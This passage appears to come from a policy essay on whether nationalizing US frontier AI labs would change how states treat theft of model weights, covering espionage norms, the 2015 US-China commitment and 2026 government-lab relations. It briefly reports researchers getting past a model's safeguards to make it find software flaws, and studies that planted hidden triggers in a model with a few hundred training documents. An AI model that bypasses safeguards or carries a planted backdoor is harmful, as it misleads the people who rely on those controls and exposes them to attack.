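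Wentz writes that placing servers near nuclear systems could deter some adversaries, but warns that it heightens the risk of escalation if an attack does occur. The deterrent cannbe separated from the risk, because what deters the attacker is fear of a mistake that would be a disaster for both countries. An attacker who does not realize that a server is near nuclear systems is more dangerous, because it is not deterred and can still set off the same alarm. Wentz also expects attackers to look for softer targets as the weapons laboratories become harder to enter. The government plans to share scientific data among agencies, companies and universities, and each new partner gives attackers another way in.

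The argument depends on where the government puts a nationalized model and what it uses it for. A privately owned model on a Los Alamos supercomputer might already look like part of the nuclear deterrent, while a state-owned laboratory that stayed in its old offices, with no military systems on its network, would not look much like it. Ownership would matter if the government used it to move frontier development next to the weapons programs, or to build the models into nuclear command. The government could also announce that it would treat theft as an attack on the deterrent, but a rival might doubt this, given how calmly American officials spoke in 2015 about the theft of fighter designs.

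### A simple model of the thief's decision

A larger threat deters only if the thief thinks it might be carried out. To see how the size and the likelihood of a response trade off, suppose that a state treats the theft as a gamble and goes ahead when

pV > C + qR

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the model to the thief, C is the cost of the operation, q is the chance that the victim's government answers, and R is the harm that its answer does to the thief. Better counterintelligence lowers p and raises C. Retaliation and escalation raise R. A long prison sentence may raise C a little, by making insiders harder to recruit. If model theft became accepted intelligence work, q would fall.

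Suppose, for illustration, that the US government responds to half of all thefts from companies, and each response costs the thief $2 billion. The expected penalty, qR, is $1 billion. If after nationalization each response costs the thief $6 billion, but the government responds to only one theft in ten, the expected penalty falls to $0.6 billion, even though the penalty when the government does respond has tripled.

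The two penalties are equal when q × $6 billion = $1 billion, so the break-even chance of a response is one in six, or about 17 percent. If nationalization makes the response three times as severe, it deters better only if the chance of a response falls by less than a factor of three. People who expect nationalization to legitimize theft and people who expect it to deter theft can therefore agree that a state would respond more harshly, but still disagree about whether it would respond often enough.

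The chance that a government answers a theft also has two parts: the chance that it identifies the thief, and the chance that it then answers. If investigators identify the thief in three of every four thefts, the government must answer about 22 percent of those cases to answer one in six thefts overall. If better access to the laboratory's records let investigators identify every thief, the government would need to answer only about 17 percent. Good counterintelligence could therefore make up for some of the lost willingness to punish.

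State ownership may have a larger effect on the chance of success. Suppose the model is worth $3 billion to the thief, and the operation costs $100 million and has a 30 percent chance of success. The table adds the two penalties above, then varies the security and the model's value.

| Target | Expected gain (pV) | Expected cost (C + qR) | Does the thief proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $0.9 billion | $1.1 billion | No |
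| State, with the same security | $0.9 billion | $0.7 billion | Yes |
| State, with the chance of success cut to 20 percent | $0.6 billion | $0.7 billion | No |
| State, with that security and a model worth $4 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.7 billion | Yes |

With these numbers, nationalization makes the theft worth attempting, better security deters it, and a modest increase in how much the rival values the model makes it worth attempting again. Different numbers would give different results, and nobody has measured the real ones. A rival would also have to guess them, and whether it is deterred depends on its own estimates.

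The model also assumes that a state cares only about averages, which is doubtful where nuclear weapons are involved. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a conflict that did $1 trillion of damage would add $1 billion to the expected cost, more than the $0.6 billion penalty in the example. A cautious government might give that possibility even more weight than this, and a reckless one might ignore it. The model has no term for what the response would cost the United States, although a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt the country making it. It also treats each theft as a single event, while real intelligence services try again and watch what happened to the last one that was caught.

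The most important number may be V. If a rival thought that a frontier model would decide an economic or military contest, it might value a copy at $50 billion. A 20 percent chance of getting it would then be worth $10 billion, so even a certain $6 billion penalty would not deter the attempt. With the state penalty from the example, security would have to push the chance of success below about 1.4 percent to deter it. At such stakes the owner's power to punish hardly affects the decision, and the laboratory has to rely on keeping the thief out.

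## The case that ownership changes little because the labs are already state targets

Nationalization can make theft more acceptable, or more dangerous for the thief, only if other states see private and state laboratories differently, and rivals may not. An intelligence officer in Beijing who is choosing targets will want to know what a laboratory's models can do and who uses them. Who owns the laboratory may hardly matter if American spies already use its models.

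On this view, the American laboratories became state targets when they began working for the state, and a later government purchase would only confirm that status. It is hard to establish whether other governments already regard stealing the models as normal spying on a state. Most of the evidence concerns how close the laboratories and the US government became in 2026.

### Government ties in 2026

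Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had some of the closest ties to the government. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and in the national laboratories, and the first to supply custom models to national-security customers. He listed uses including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

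Amodei wrote that statement to refuse the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the wording, and Amodei refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied to an American company. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

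Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a California judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

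The dispute shows how much the government wanted control over a private company's model, but also that it lacked that control. It could only stop buying from the company and tell its contractors to do the same. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have changed the terms by order.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos despite the ban. The Financial Times later reported, according to TechSpot, that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, guiding its use of Mythos and customizing the model for it. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations, according to Tom's Hardware. The agency was reportedly using the model to study Chinese networks, which would give China's intelligence services a strong reason to want a copy. With one, they could look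 for the flaws the NSA was likely to find in Chinese networks and fix them first.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that created a more regular process for giving the government early access to new models. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless called it "voluntary in form", and The Cairo Review described reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access whether or not any rule required it.

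Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also act without a company's consent. On June 9 Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with strong safeguards for general use. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

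The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique, although it maintained that much weaker models could find the same flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and significant computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

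Ownership did not change, yet for 18 days the government decided who could use a commercial product. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), who work in Britain, point out that businesses and government users in allied countries, including Britain, lost access without warning. They conclude that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, whatever its alliances. Allied governments that have had this experience may find it harder to think of an American laboratory as an ordinary company, and they are among the governments the United States would ask for help after a theft.

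### Degrees of state involvement

"Nationalization" is a loose word for all this. The table sets out five degrees of involvement, in order of how much the government owns.

| Degree | Example | Who owns the model? | What can the government decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon contract | The company | How to use what it bought, within the contract's terms |
| Reporting duties and early access | The June 2026 order, which is voluntary | The company | Little, unless it also uses a power such as export controls |
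| Minority shareholding | The federal stake in Intel | The company | Depends on the votes and board seats that come with the shares |
| Government-owned, contractor-run laboratory | Los Alamos | Mostly the government | Goals, budget, security and which contractor runs it |
| Full ownership | No leading American AI laboratory | The government | Everything |

More ownership does not always mean more control. A shareholder with 5 percent and no special rights has less control over a laboratory than an official who can suspend its best model in an afternoon.

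The Cairo Review's essay predicts that Washington will tighten its control in stages. The government would first demand information through reports and tests, then require its permission for some training and releases, and then draw the laboratories into classified work. It would seriously consider a takeover only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The process began before Trump returned to office. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. A recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, but the essay treats this as early contingency planning.

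Federal shareholdings became a public issue in June 2026. Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) reported that on June 5 Trump said companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, which would become their partner. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part.

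OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing a public stake in AI laboratories with the White House for more than a year. In the version the Financial Times reported around the start of July, every leading American laboratory would put 5 percent of its shares into a public fund modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents an annual dividend. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 percent of the leading companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. His bill would also give the government voting shares and board seats, which would let it block corporate decisions, Free Press Journal reported.

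In August 2025 the US government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip manufacturing. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a deal with the AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress, and quotes a person familiar with OpenAI's talks who called them very preliminary. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (August 2026), still treated the fund as an open question and suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic might want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. No laboratory appears to have handed over any shares since.

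A 5 percent stake would probably change very little about how other states see OpenAI. Nobody seems to have argued that the Intel stake, which is almost twice as large, made Intel's designs legitimate targets for foreign spies. But under the Sanders plan, the government would own half of a laboratory and could block its decisions. Chinese officials could then reasonably call it a state laboratory, even if private investors held the other half.

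### How China sees the American laboratories

Chinese officials may already see American AI labs as part of the state, even if the government owns no shares in them. The Cairo Review's essay argues that American companies have given China reasons to see them as part of "a national-security project". The heads of the labs warn that frontier AI could enable catastrophic cyber or biological attacks, and some compare it to nuclear weapons. The more convincing these warnings are, the stronger the case for keeping the technology from China, and the more a lab's safety policy looks to Beijing like part of American strategy. If Chinese officials already assume that the companies and the government work together, they may take a chief executive's nuclear comparison as a signal of what the government intends. The presence of a former NSA director on OpenAI's board may give them another reason to make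 that assumption.

According to the essay, Chinese analysts regard the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security once AI becomes strategically important. This evidence is second-hand, since the essay neither names nor quotes the analysts. Their reading is also not quite accurate, because Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost a customer. Clear statements from the Chinese government would be better evidence, but they are unlikely to exist, because an official who called American laboratories fair targets would come close to admitting the theft.

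The behavior of Chinese hackers is a little more informative. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign, and attributed the group with high confidence to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski describe roughly thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The hackers seem to have gone after public and private targets together, but this does not show whether they expected a milder response from one kind than from the other.

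Another reason to expect Chinese officials to look past formal ownership is that Beijing directs private companies at home, and they may well assume that Washington does too. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Beijing can direct a private laboratory through licensing, government purchases, technical standards and the supply of computing power, so it rarely needs to own one. State-owned companies also build large computing platforms and draw private firms into national projects. Beijing has reasons to avoid a takeover as well, since it could drive away the researchers a laboratory depends on, and a 2025 law reaffirmed that private business is an important part of the Chinese economy.

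Many American analysts make the same assumption about China, and describe its private laboratories as nationalized in all but name. If the United States ignores formal ownership when it decides whether to spy on DeepSeek, it can hardly object that Anthropic is privately owned when China spies on it. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic's engineers have reportedly worked inside an American spy agency. If that is right, and if a laboratory becomes a fair target by working for the state, then the American laboratories are fairer targets than the Chinese ones.

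### What a private victim still provides

Formal ownership could still matter after a theft, because a government can credibly protest on a company's behalf only while the company is private. If China copied Anthropic's weights today, American officials could make Hayden's complaint about an unfair fight between a state and a company, and allies with companies of their own could repeat it without embarrassment. If the government owned Anthropic, Clapper's remark about glass houses would apply instead.

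The Trump administration has preserved its ability to make this complaint even while drawing closer to the laboratories. The June order lists the protection of American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries" among its aims, and it makes the government's early access subject to rules that protect the developer's property. An American diplomat would find the Pentagon dispute awkward to bring up, but it also supports the complaint, because a company that refused Hegseth's demand, sued his department and won one of its two cases is plainly not a branch of the government.

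Formal ownership is also easy to check. Work for the state is a matter of degree, and most large technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, sell to governments. If such work were enough to make a company a fair target, the rule against commercial espionage would protect hardly any company worth spying on. Governments that want to preserve the rule therefore have a reason to insist on formal ownership as the test, even where the distinction looks artificial.

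But an ownership test, though easy to check, is also easy to exploit. A government could take all the control it wanted, leave the shares in private hands and still complain on behalf of a private victim. The essay in The Cairo Review predicts roughly this outcome in the United States, where laboratories would remain privately owned but have security clearances, classified work, mandatory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis. China could claim the same protection for the companies it steers. Other governments would probably take such complaints less seriously as state control grew, and China may already dismiss those from the United States.

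Whether a lab is formally private matters more for some models than for others. The United States can complain convincingly on behalf of a company that has lost a product it sells to the public. But if the thieves took a version of Mythos that Anthropic's engineers had customized for the NSA, American officials would be complaining about the loss of a spying tool, and few governments would care who owned it. A single theft could fit both descriptions, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Whoever copies the weights of the public product also gets most of what the government's hackers use.

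## Whether the rule depends on who owns the model or on what the theft is for

The 2015 commitment forbids theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" and does not mention who owns what the thief takes. A Chinese agency would therefore not break it by copying the weights of a private American company's model for the Chinese army, but would break it by copying a US government model with the intent of giving it to a Chinese company to sell. Nationalization would leave this written rule unchanged. It might still change how governments react to a theft, mainly because they usually learn who the victim is long before they learn what the thief wanted.

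### The wording of the rule

Both governments published the same sentence, China in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) and the United States in the White House's list. The Chinese list also contains a broader promise, in an item on trade in technology, that "states should not conduct or knowingly support misappropriation of intellectual property" to give their companies an advantage. This promise does not mention computers, so it covers the bribed engineer with a hard drive, whom the cyber commitment leaves out. It uses the weaker word "should", but it has the same commercial-purpose condition and does not mention an owner either.

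Officials were just as careful when they spoke. According to the USC US-China Institute's transcript, Obama said that the United States "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain", which did not rule out economic espionage for other purposes. Carrier Management reported that in June 2016 Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that China opposed "commercial cyber-espionage activities in all forms", but neither she nor Obama explained what makes espionage commercial.

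The commitment would probably protect model weights whoever owned them. It covers intellectual property, "including trade secrets or other confidential business information". Those are only examples, and governments can own intellectual property too, although the personnel records that hackers took in 2015 would not qualify. A lawyer might still argue that the wording implies a commercial owner, since a government agency does not obviously have business information. It would therefore be easier to argue that the commitment covers a laboratory with subscribers than one that worked only for the military.

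PPD-28, Obama's 2014 directive to American agencies, comes closer to mentioning ownership. It banned collecting "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" for the purpose of helping American companies compete. "Private" could mean privately owned, or it could just mean confidential. If it means privately owned, an American agency could take commercial information from a foreign state laboratory and give it to an American company without violating that ban. Another part of the directive partly prevented this by forbidding agencies to use communications collected in bulk to give American companies a competitive advantage, whoever the information came from.

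President Biden revoked all but two sections and a classified annex of PPD-28 in the White House's *Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022). The commercial ban, with the word "private" still in it, moved to Executive Order 14086, published in the Federal Register as *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022). That order mentions state control as a reason to permit spying. One of the twelve objectives that can justify collection is to understand the capabilities, intentions or activities of a foreign government, or of an entity "acting on behalf of or controlled by" one, in order to protect national security.

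An NSA analyst spying on a nationalized Chinese laboratory could rely on that objective alone. For a private laboratory, the analyst would have to argue that the laboratory acted for the Chinese government or find another objective that fit, such as protecting against foreign military capabilities or cybersecurity threats. That would probably not be hard. Under American rules, then, state control makes spying on a laboratory easier to justify, but it does not permit stealing from the laboratory to benefit a company. The directive and the order cover only signals intelligence, so they do not apply to a CIA officer who recruits an engineer in person.

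### What the exceptions allow

The American version of the rule has always allowed intelligence agencies to give companies some help. Rascoff summarizes it as letting agencies help companies avoid losses but not make gains. The exceptions he lists allow agencies to warn a company that a foreign service is spying on it, which Robert Gates told Congress in 1992 the CIA did together with the FBI. Agencies may also tell a company when foreign officials are involved in its business, for example when a competitor bribes a minister to win a contract. Under a footnote in PPD-28, identifying trade violations, sanctions violations, or "government influence or direction" did not count as giving anyone a competitive advantage.

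The exception for national security is much larger. Michael Hayden explained the rule to an audience in 2015 by saying "We do not steal stuff to make you rich", and said that American agencies stole only to keep people free and safe. Rascoff doubts that anyone can separate these aims so neatly. A government that believes its security depends on the success of certain companies can steal for them and truthfully say it did so for security. The rule as Americans have practiced it seems to allow this, even when the companies profit.

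The government may give defense contractors secret intelligence directly if they need it for a special project, such as developing a weapon, according to a 1994 article by Mark Burton that Rascoff quotes. If the NSA discovered a Chinese laboratory's cheaper method of training models, it could give the method to an American laboratory that was building a model for the Pentagon and say that it had supported a weapons project. But the American laboratory's engineers would be unlikely to go back to the more expensive method for their next commercial model. If the United States can use this exception, China can too, for any company that trains models for its army.

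In 2015 the two governments recognized that "national security" could expand to cover almost anything, but they addressed the problem in the part of their agreement on foreign investment reviews, which governments use to block purchases that threaten their security. According to the outcome list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, each side promised to limit these reviews to real security concerns and not to extend them to "other broader public interest or economic issues", but the item on hacking contains no similar limit.

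The boundary has since become less clear. Burke writes that the first Trump administration began to treat economic security as part of national security in its policy toward China, which may have given Chinese officials new justifications for commercial hacking. Some Americans would like to go further. An article in Lawfare asks whether the United States should add "commercial and technological espionage" to its strategy for countering China. A government that adopted the idea as part of such a strategy could claim that all of this espionage was for security.

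### Four thefts

The table compares the written rule with the probable US reaction when a foreign state copies the weights by computer, for two kinds of owner and two kinds of purpose. The reactions are guesses based on how American officials have treated other stolen information.

| Theft | Does the 2015 commitment forbid it? | Likely American reaction | Does the reaction match the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
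| A company's model, for military use | No | Public complaint of theft, with criminal charges or sanctions | No |
| A company's model, for commercial use | Yes | The same, plus a demand that the other state keep its promise | Yes |
| A state's model, for military use | No | Expulsions, better security and perhaps quiet retaliation | Yes |
| A state's model, for commercial use | Yes | At first, the same as for military use | No |

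Nationalization moves a theft from the upper half of the table to the lower half, which changes the reaction but not the answer in the second column. Under the text of the commercial-espionage rule, a government could therefore still call the theft of its model a breach if the thief meant to help a company, contrary to the argument that it no longer could. It is less certain whether the government would do so, or whether anyone would believe it.

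The US has reacted to past thefts in ways that match the rule. In 2014 the government charged five Chinese officers over the hacking of six American entities in nuclear power, metals and solar products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. In September 2015 Obama called the cyber theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". The government responded with more restraint to thefts of its own data, partly because officials regarded them as traditional espionage, according to a Washington Post report that Rascoff cites.

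If hackers stole a company's model for a foreign army, the reaction would probably be harsher than the rule suggests. US criminal law does not follow the rule, since the Economic Espionage Act covers theft that benefits a foreign government in any way. The company would also complain to Congress about losing its most valuable asset, whatever the thief planned to do with it. And officials might not know the plan, because hackers who copy weights for an army can leave the same traces on the victim's network as hackers who copy them for a company.

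Officials can apply the rule more faithfully when the purpose of a theft is obvious. Clapper tolerated the theft of stealth fighter designs from private contractors, probably because he was judging by purpose and not by ownership. The designs were clearly stolen for military use, not commercial gain. The theft of data on about half of all Americans from the credit bureau Equifax is harder to classify. Lohn mentions it but does not say whether it was the kind of hacking that Americans had hoped to rule out in 2015. Equifax is a private company, but such data is useful for finding people to recruit as spies.

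If a state's model is stolen for commercial use, nationalization could lead the United States to forfeit a complaint it was entitled to make. Investigators would first discover that someone had broken into a government program. Intelligence officials would recognize the kind of operation they run themselves, and might say so in public, as Hayden and Clapper did in 2015. Evidence that a Chinese company was using the model might take another year to appear. The government would then have to explain why it was calling the theft a broken promise after treating it as ordinary espionage.

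In most of these cases, officials infer the purpose of a theft from who owns the target. This worked well enough for a steel company and a personnel agency, because a spy who breaks into a steelmaker probably wants to help a competitor and one who breaks into a personnel agency probably does not. If the US government nationalized an AI laboratory, people would guess differently about a thief's motive even if the motive had not changed.

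### One copy, several uses

The owner of a frontier model is a poor clue to a thief's purpose, because the same copy of the weights can serve an army, a spy agency and a company at once. The army could use the model to plan operations and the spy agency could use it to find flaws in foreign software, while the company sold subscriptions to it. A thief that wanted the model only for its military uses would still have to take a model with commercial uses too.

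Lohn's 2026 testimony describes both security and commercial motives for China to steal American AI. The best models are starting to give their users a tactical advantage in hacking, and the companies that build them hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which any spy agency would want. Stolen weights, training methods or chips could also strengthen China's AI industry and weaken American markets and influence. Lohn calls China's incentives "mixed" partly because China does not seem to want all the American technology it could get. It blocks American AI services, and when Lohn testified it had reportedly bought none of the AI chips that the United States had recently agreed to sell it.

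The rule is especially hard to apply to theft meant to weaken American markets. Chinese developers often compete by giving their models away, and Lohn says that even major American companies use these models, because the companies can run them on their own servers. If China stole a frontier model and published the weights, it could ruin the American laboratory's business. But no Chinese company would gain an advantage over its other competitors, since they could all download the same weights. Two readings of the rule then seem defensible. China could claim that it intended to reduce American power, which is a political purpose. The United States would probably reply that the whole Chinese technology sector had benefited, and that the commitment covers "commercial sectors" as well as companies.

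Even when a company clearly benefits, the commitment does not specify how much commercial intent would violate it. It has at least three possible readings. A theft might violate it if the thief had any commercial purpose, if the commercial purpose was the main one, or if it was decisive, meaning that the thief would not have acted without it. The table shows how much these readings differ, using the earlier example in which a thief has a 30 percent chance of success and expects the operation and any punishment to cost $1.1 billion. It varies how much the model is worth to the thief's army and to its companies.

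| Value to the army | Value to companies | Any commercial purpose | Main purpose | Decisive purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $3 billion | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| $5 billion | $8 billion | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| $5 billion | $3 billion | Breach | No breach | No breach |

If the model is worth $2 billion to the army, the expected military gain is only $0.6 billion, so the thief would not act for the army alone. The companies' gain makes the theft worthwhile and is therefore decisive. At $5 billion, the expected military gain is $1.5 billion, and the thief would go ahead for the army alone. The threshold is $1.1 billion divided by 0.3, or about $3.7 billion. Above that, the commercial purpose is not decisive, however much the companies gain.

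As models become more useful to armies and spy agencies, more thefts will pass that threshold. A thief will prefer the reading on the right of the table, and a victim the one on the left. On the victim's reading, almost any state with an AI industry would break the promise by stealing a frontier model, because it would be hard to believe that nobody had thought of helping the industry. The promise would eventually protect no frontier model on the thief's reading. Burke suspects that Chinese leaders may already reason as the thief would about technology with both civilian and military uses. This is one of several explanations Burke offers for the decline of the agreement, and another is that China never meant to keep it for long.

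The 2015 commitment also covers only the thief's intention at the time of the theft. An agency could copy a model for the army, decide a year later to share it with a company, and argue that it had kept the commitment. A rule about how stolen models are used would close this gap. Clapper's 2013 denial covered both stealing for American companies and passing them the results, but the 2015 commitment covers only stealing for companies. A ban on passing stolen models to companies would also be somewhat easier to check than a ban based on intentions, which may never become public. If a company sold access to a stolen model, anyone could compare its answers with those of the original.

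### Companies with government contracts

When a private company works for the government, spies have a security reason to break into its network. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) describes a case from the first year of the commitment. The security company FireEye found that hackers, apparently Chinese, had broken into at least two American companies in 2016. They had installed back doors that would let them return later, but FireEye saw no evidence that they had taken data.

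Both companies had government contracts. Laura Galante, a FireEye analyst, thought the hackers might plausibly be using the companies to reach information about government or military people and projects. Reuters noted that such information remained "fair game" under the 2015 commitment. FireEye had some reason to doubt a commercial motive, since it had seen Chinese intrusions fall steeply over the previous two years. But the published evidence about these two companies consisted of little more than their contracts. A hacker who wanted their commercial secrets could have used the same method to break in and left the same back doors.

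So a government contract can be enough to make an intrusion look like normal espionage, at least to an outside analyst with little other evidence. By that standard, the leading American AI laboratories were already plausible targets in 2026, and full state ownership would strengthen the presumption that an intrusion was normal espionage. Selling to the public would do little to weaken it. The two companies in FireEye's report may well have had commercial customers too, and Galante still looked to their government work to explain the intrusions.

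A laboratory could try to separate its government work from its public products by running different models on different networks. A theft from the commercial network would then look commercial, even if the state owned both. This might work if the laboratory trained a separate model for the military, but it would not work if the government and public models used the same underlying weights, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do.

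### State-owned companies

The reported surveillance of Petrobras, an oil company controlled by the Brazilian government, is the nearest precedent for spying on a state-owned business with paying customers. When the reports appeared in September 2013, President Dilma Rousseff said the spying, if proven, was industrial espionage, according to a Reuters report that Rascoff cites. Brazil evidently did not think that state ownership made the company a fair target.

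Both governments argued about the purpose of the spying rather than who owned Petrobras, though they disagreed about what had happened. In the American defense, Clapper relied on his denial that the agencies stole for American companies. He could have pointed out instead that Petrobras belonged to a government, and that governments spy on governments.

The precedent only partly helps a nationalized American laboratory with subscribers. If China copied its model, the US government could call the theft industrial espionage, as Rousseff did, and the laboratory's commercial sales would make the charge more credible. China could then answer, as Clapper did, that it had not acted to help its companies. The United States would struggle to reject that answer because it relied on the same one in 2013.

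Partial government ownership makes it look more sensible to judge a theft by its purpose. In 2014, American prosecutors named the reactor builder Westinghouse as one of the victims of Chinese hacking. The Trump administration has since made about 30 deals involving companies, including Westinghouse, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. If Chinese hackers robbed Westinghouse again to help a Chinese reactor company, it is hard to imagine American officials accepting that Washington's involvement had made the theft legitimate. They would say that the purpose was the same as before. They could say this about a nationalized laboratory too, but it would be less convincing the more the laboratory did for the military.

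State ownership of the laboratory that receives stolen secrets can also matter. The commitment mentions "companies" without requiring them to be private, and the American charges in 2014 concerned secrets that would help Chinese competitors, some of them state-owned. A state laboratory that sells its models therefore probably counts as a company. If the US government nationalized Anthropic and kept its subscription business, the NSA could not give it stolen Chinese research to improve its sales. But the NSA could give it the same research without breaking the commitment or the executive order if the government turned it into an agency with no customers. American nationalization could therefore expand what American spies are allowed to steal, and China could make the same change to its own laboratories.

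Selling to the public also exposes a state laboratory to distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the laboratory's outputs without needing to break in. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing this. Lohn testified that it is uncertain whether distillation counts as economic espionage under US law, or whether it breaks hacking and copyright laws. A government that owned the laboratory would face the same uncertainty. It could stop selling to the public, but it would then lose the customers who made its complaints about commercial espionage plausible.

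### Private companies with suspected state ties

The Huawei case shows how the United States has treated a private company that it suspected of working for a foreign state. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents that Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker that says its employees own it. The agency reportedly wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army and to learn how to spy on foreign customers through the equipment Huawei sold them. It also obtained the secret source code of some products.

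The American rule allowed the NSA's reported intrusion into Huawei's network. PPD-28's footnote exempted searches for signs of "government influence or direction", and spying on Huawei's foreign customers was ordinary intelligence work. The White House responded to the reports by repeating that it did not give such intelligence to American companies. Source code is about as valuable to an equipment maker as model weights are to an AI laboratory. If the NSA could take source code from a private company for security reasons, China can say that its agencies may copy a private laboratory's weights to find out what the NSA does with them. China would not need to prove beforehand that the laboratory worked for the government, because the NSA reportedly entered Huawei's network partly to look for that kind of proof.

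A nationalized American laboratory that sold its models abroad would be what American officials suspected Huawei of being, a supplier of important technology controlled by a foreign state. Its customers' governments would have a defensive reason to inspect the models closely. Lohn mentions studies in which 250 training documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and thinks Chinese officials have probably read those studies. An agency that copied the weights to search for triggers could claim a security purpose without relying on a suspicion of state control, because that control would be public knowledge.

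This argument would be awkward for China, which already blocks American AI services and has few users at home to protect. It would suit an American ally better. A European government whose ministries relied on the model could reasonably want to know what the American government had put into it, and if the laboratory refused an inspection, the ally's intelligence service might decide to steal a copy.

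## What international law says about taking a state's model or a company's

No general treaty forbids espionage in peacetime. The 2015 commitment is political, and the criminal statutes that governments use against spies are national laws. A government that wanted to call the theft of a model a breach of international law would have to rely on broader rules, mainly those protecting state sovereignty. Those rules usually depend on where the data was and what the intruder did to it, and seldom on who owned it. State ownership helps a few legal arguments, but they tend to work best for the kind of laboratory that has the weakest political grounds for complaint.

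### Permitted, forbidden or unregulated

Asaf Lubin's *The Liberty to Spy* (2020) sorts the older scholarship into three camps, which hold that spying is legal, illegal or neither. All three appeared in one volume of essays from the early 1960s, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Julius Stone described a system of "reciprocally tolerated espionage". Quincy Wright called spying an illegal intervention in another state's affairs. Richard Falk doubted that debating its legality was useful.

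People who think the law permits spying can cite the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which an international court held that states are free to do whatever no rule prohibits. Some go further and argue that states have spied for so long that custom now permits it. A practice becomes customary law only if it is general and states believe that the law allows or requires it. Buchan (2016), in *The International Legal Regulation of State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, argues that spying meets neither condition, because other states cannot accept or oppose a practice that happens in secret, and states caught spying rarely claim a legal right to do it. President Obama defended the NSA's surveillance as necessary for national security, but never as lawful under international law.

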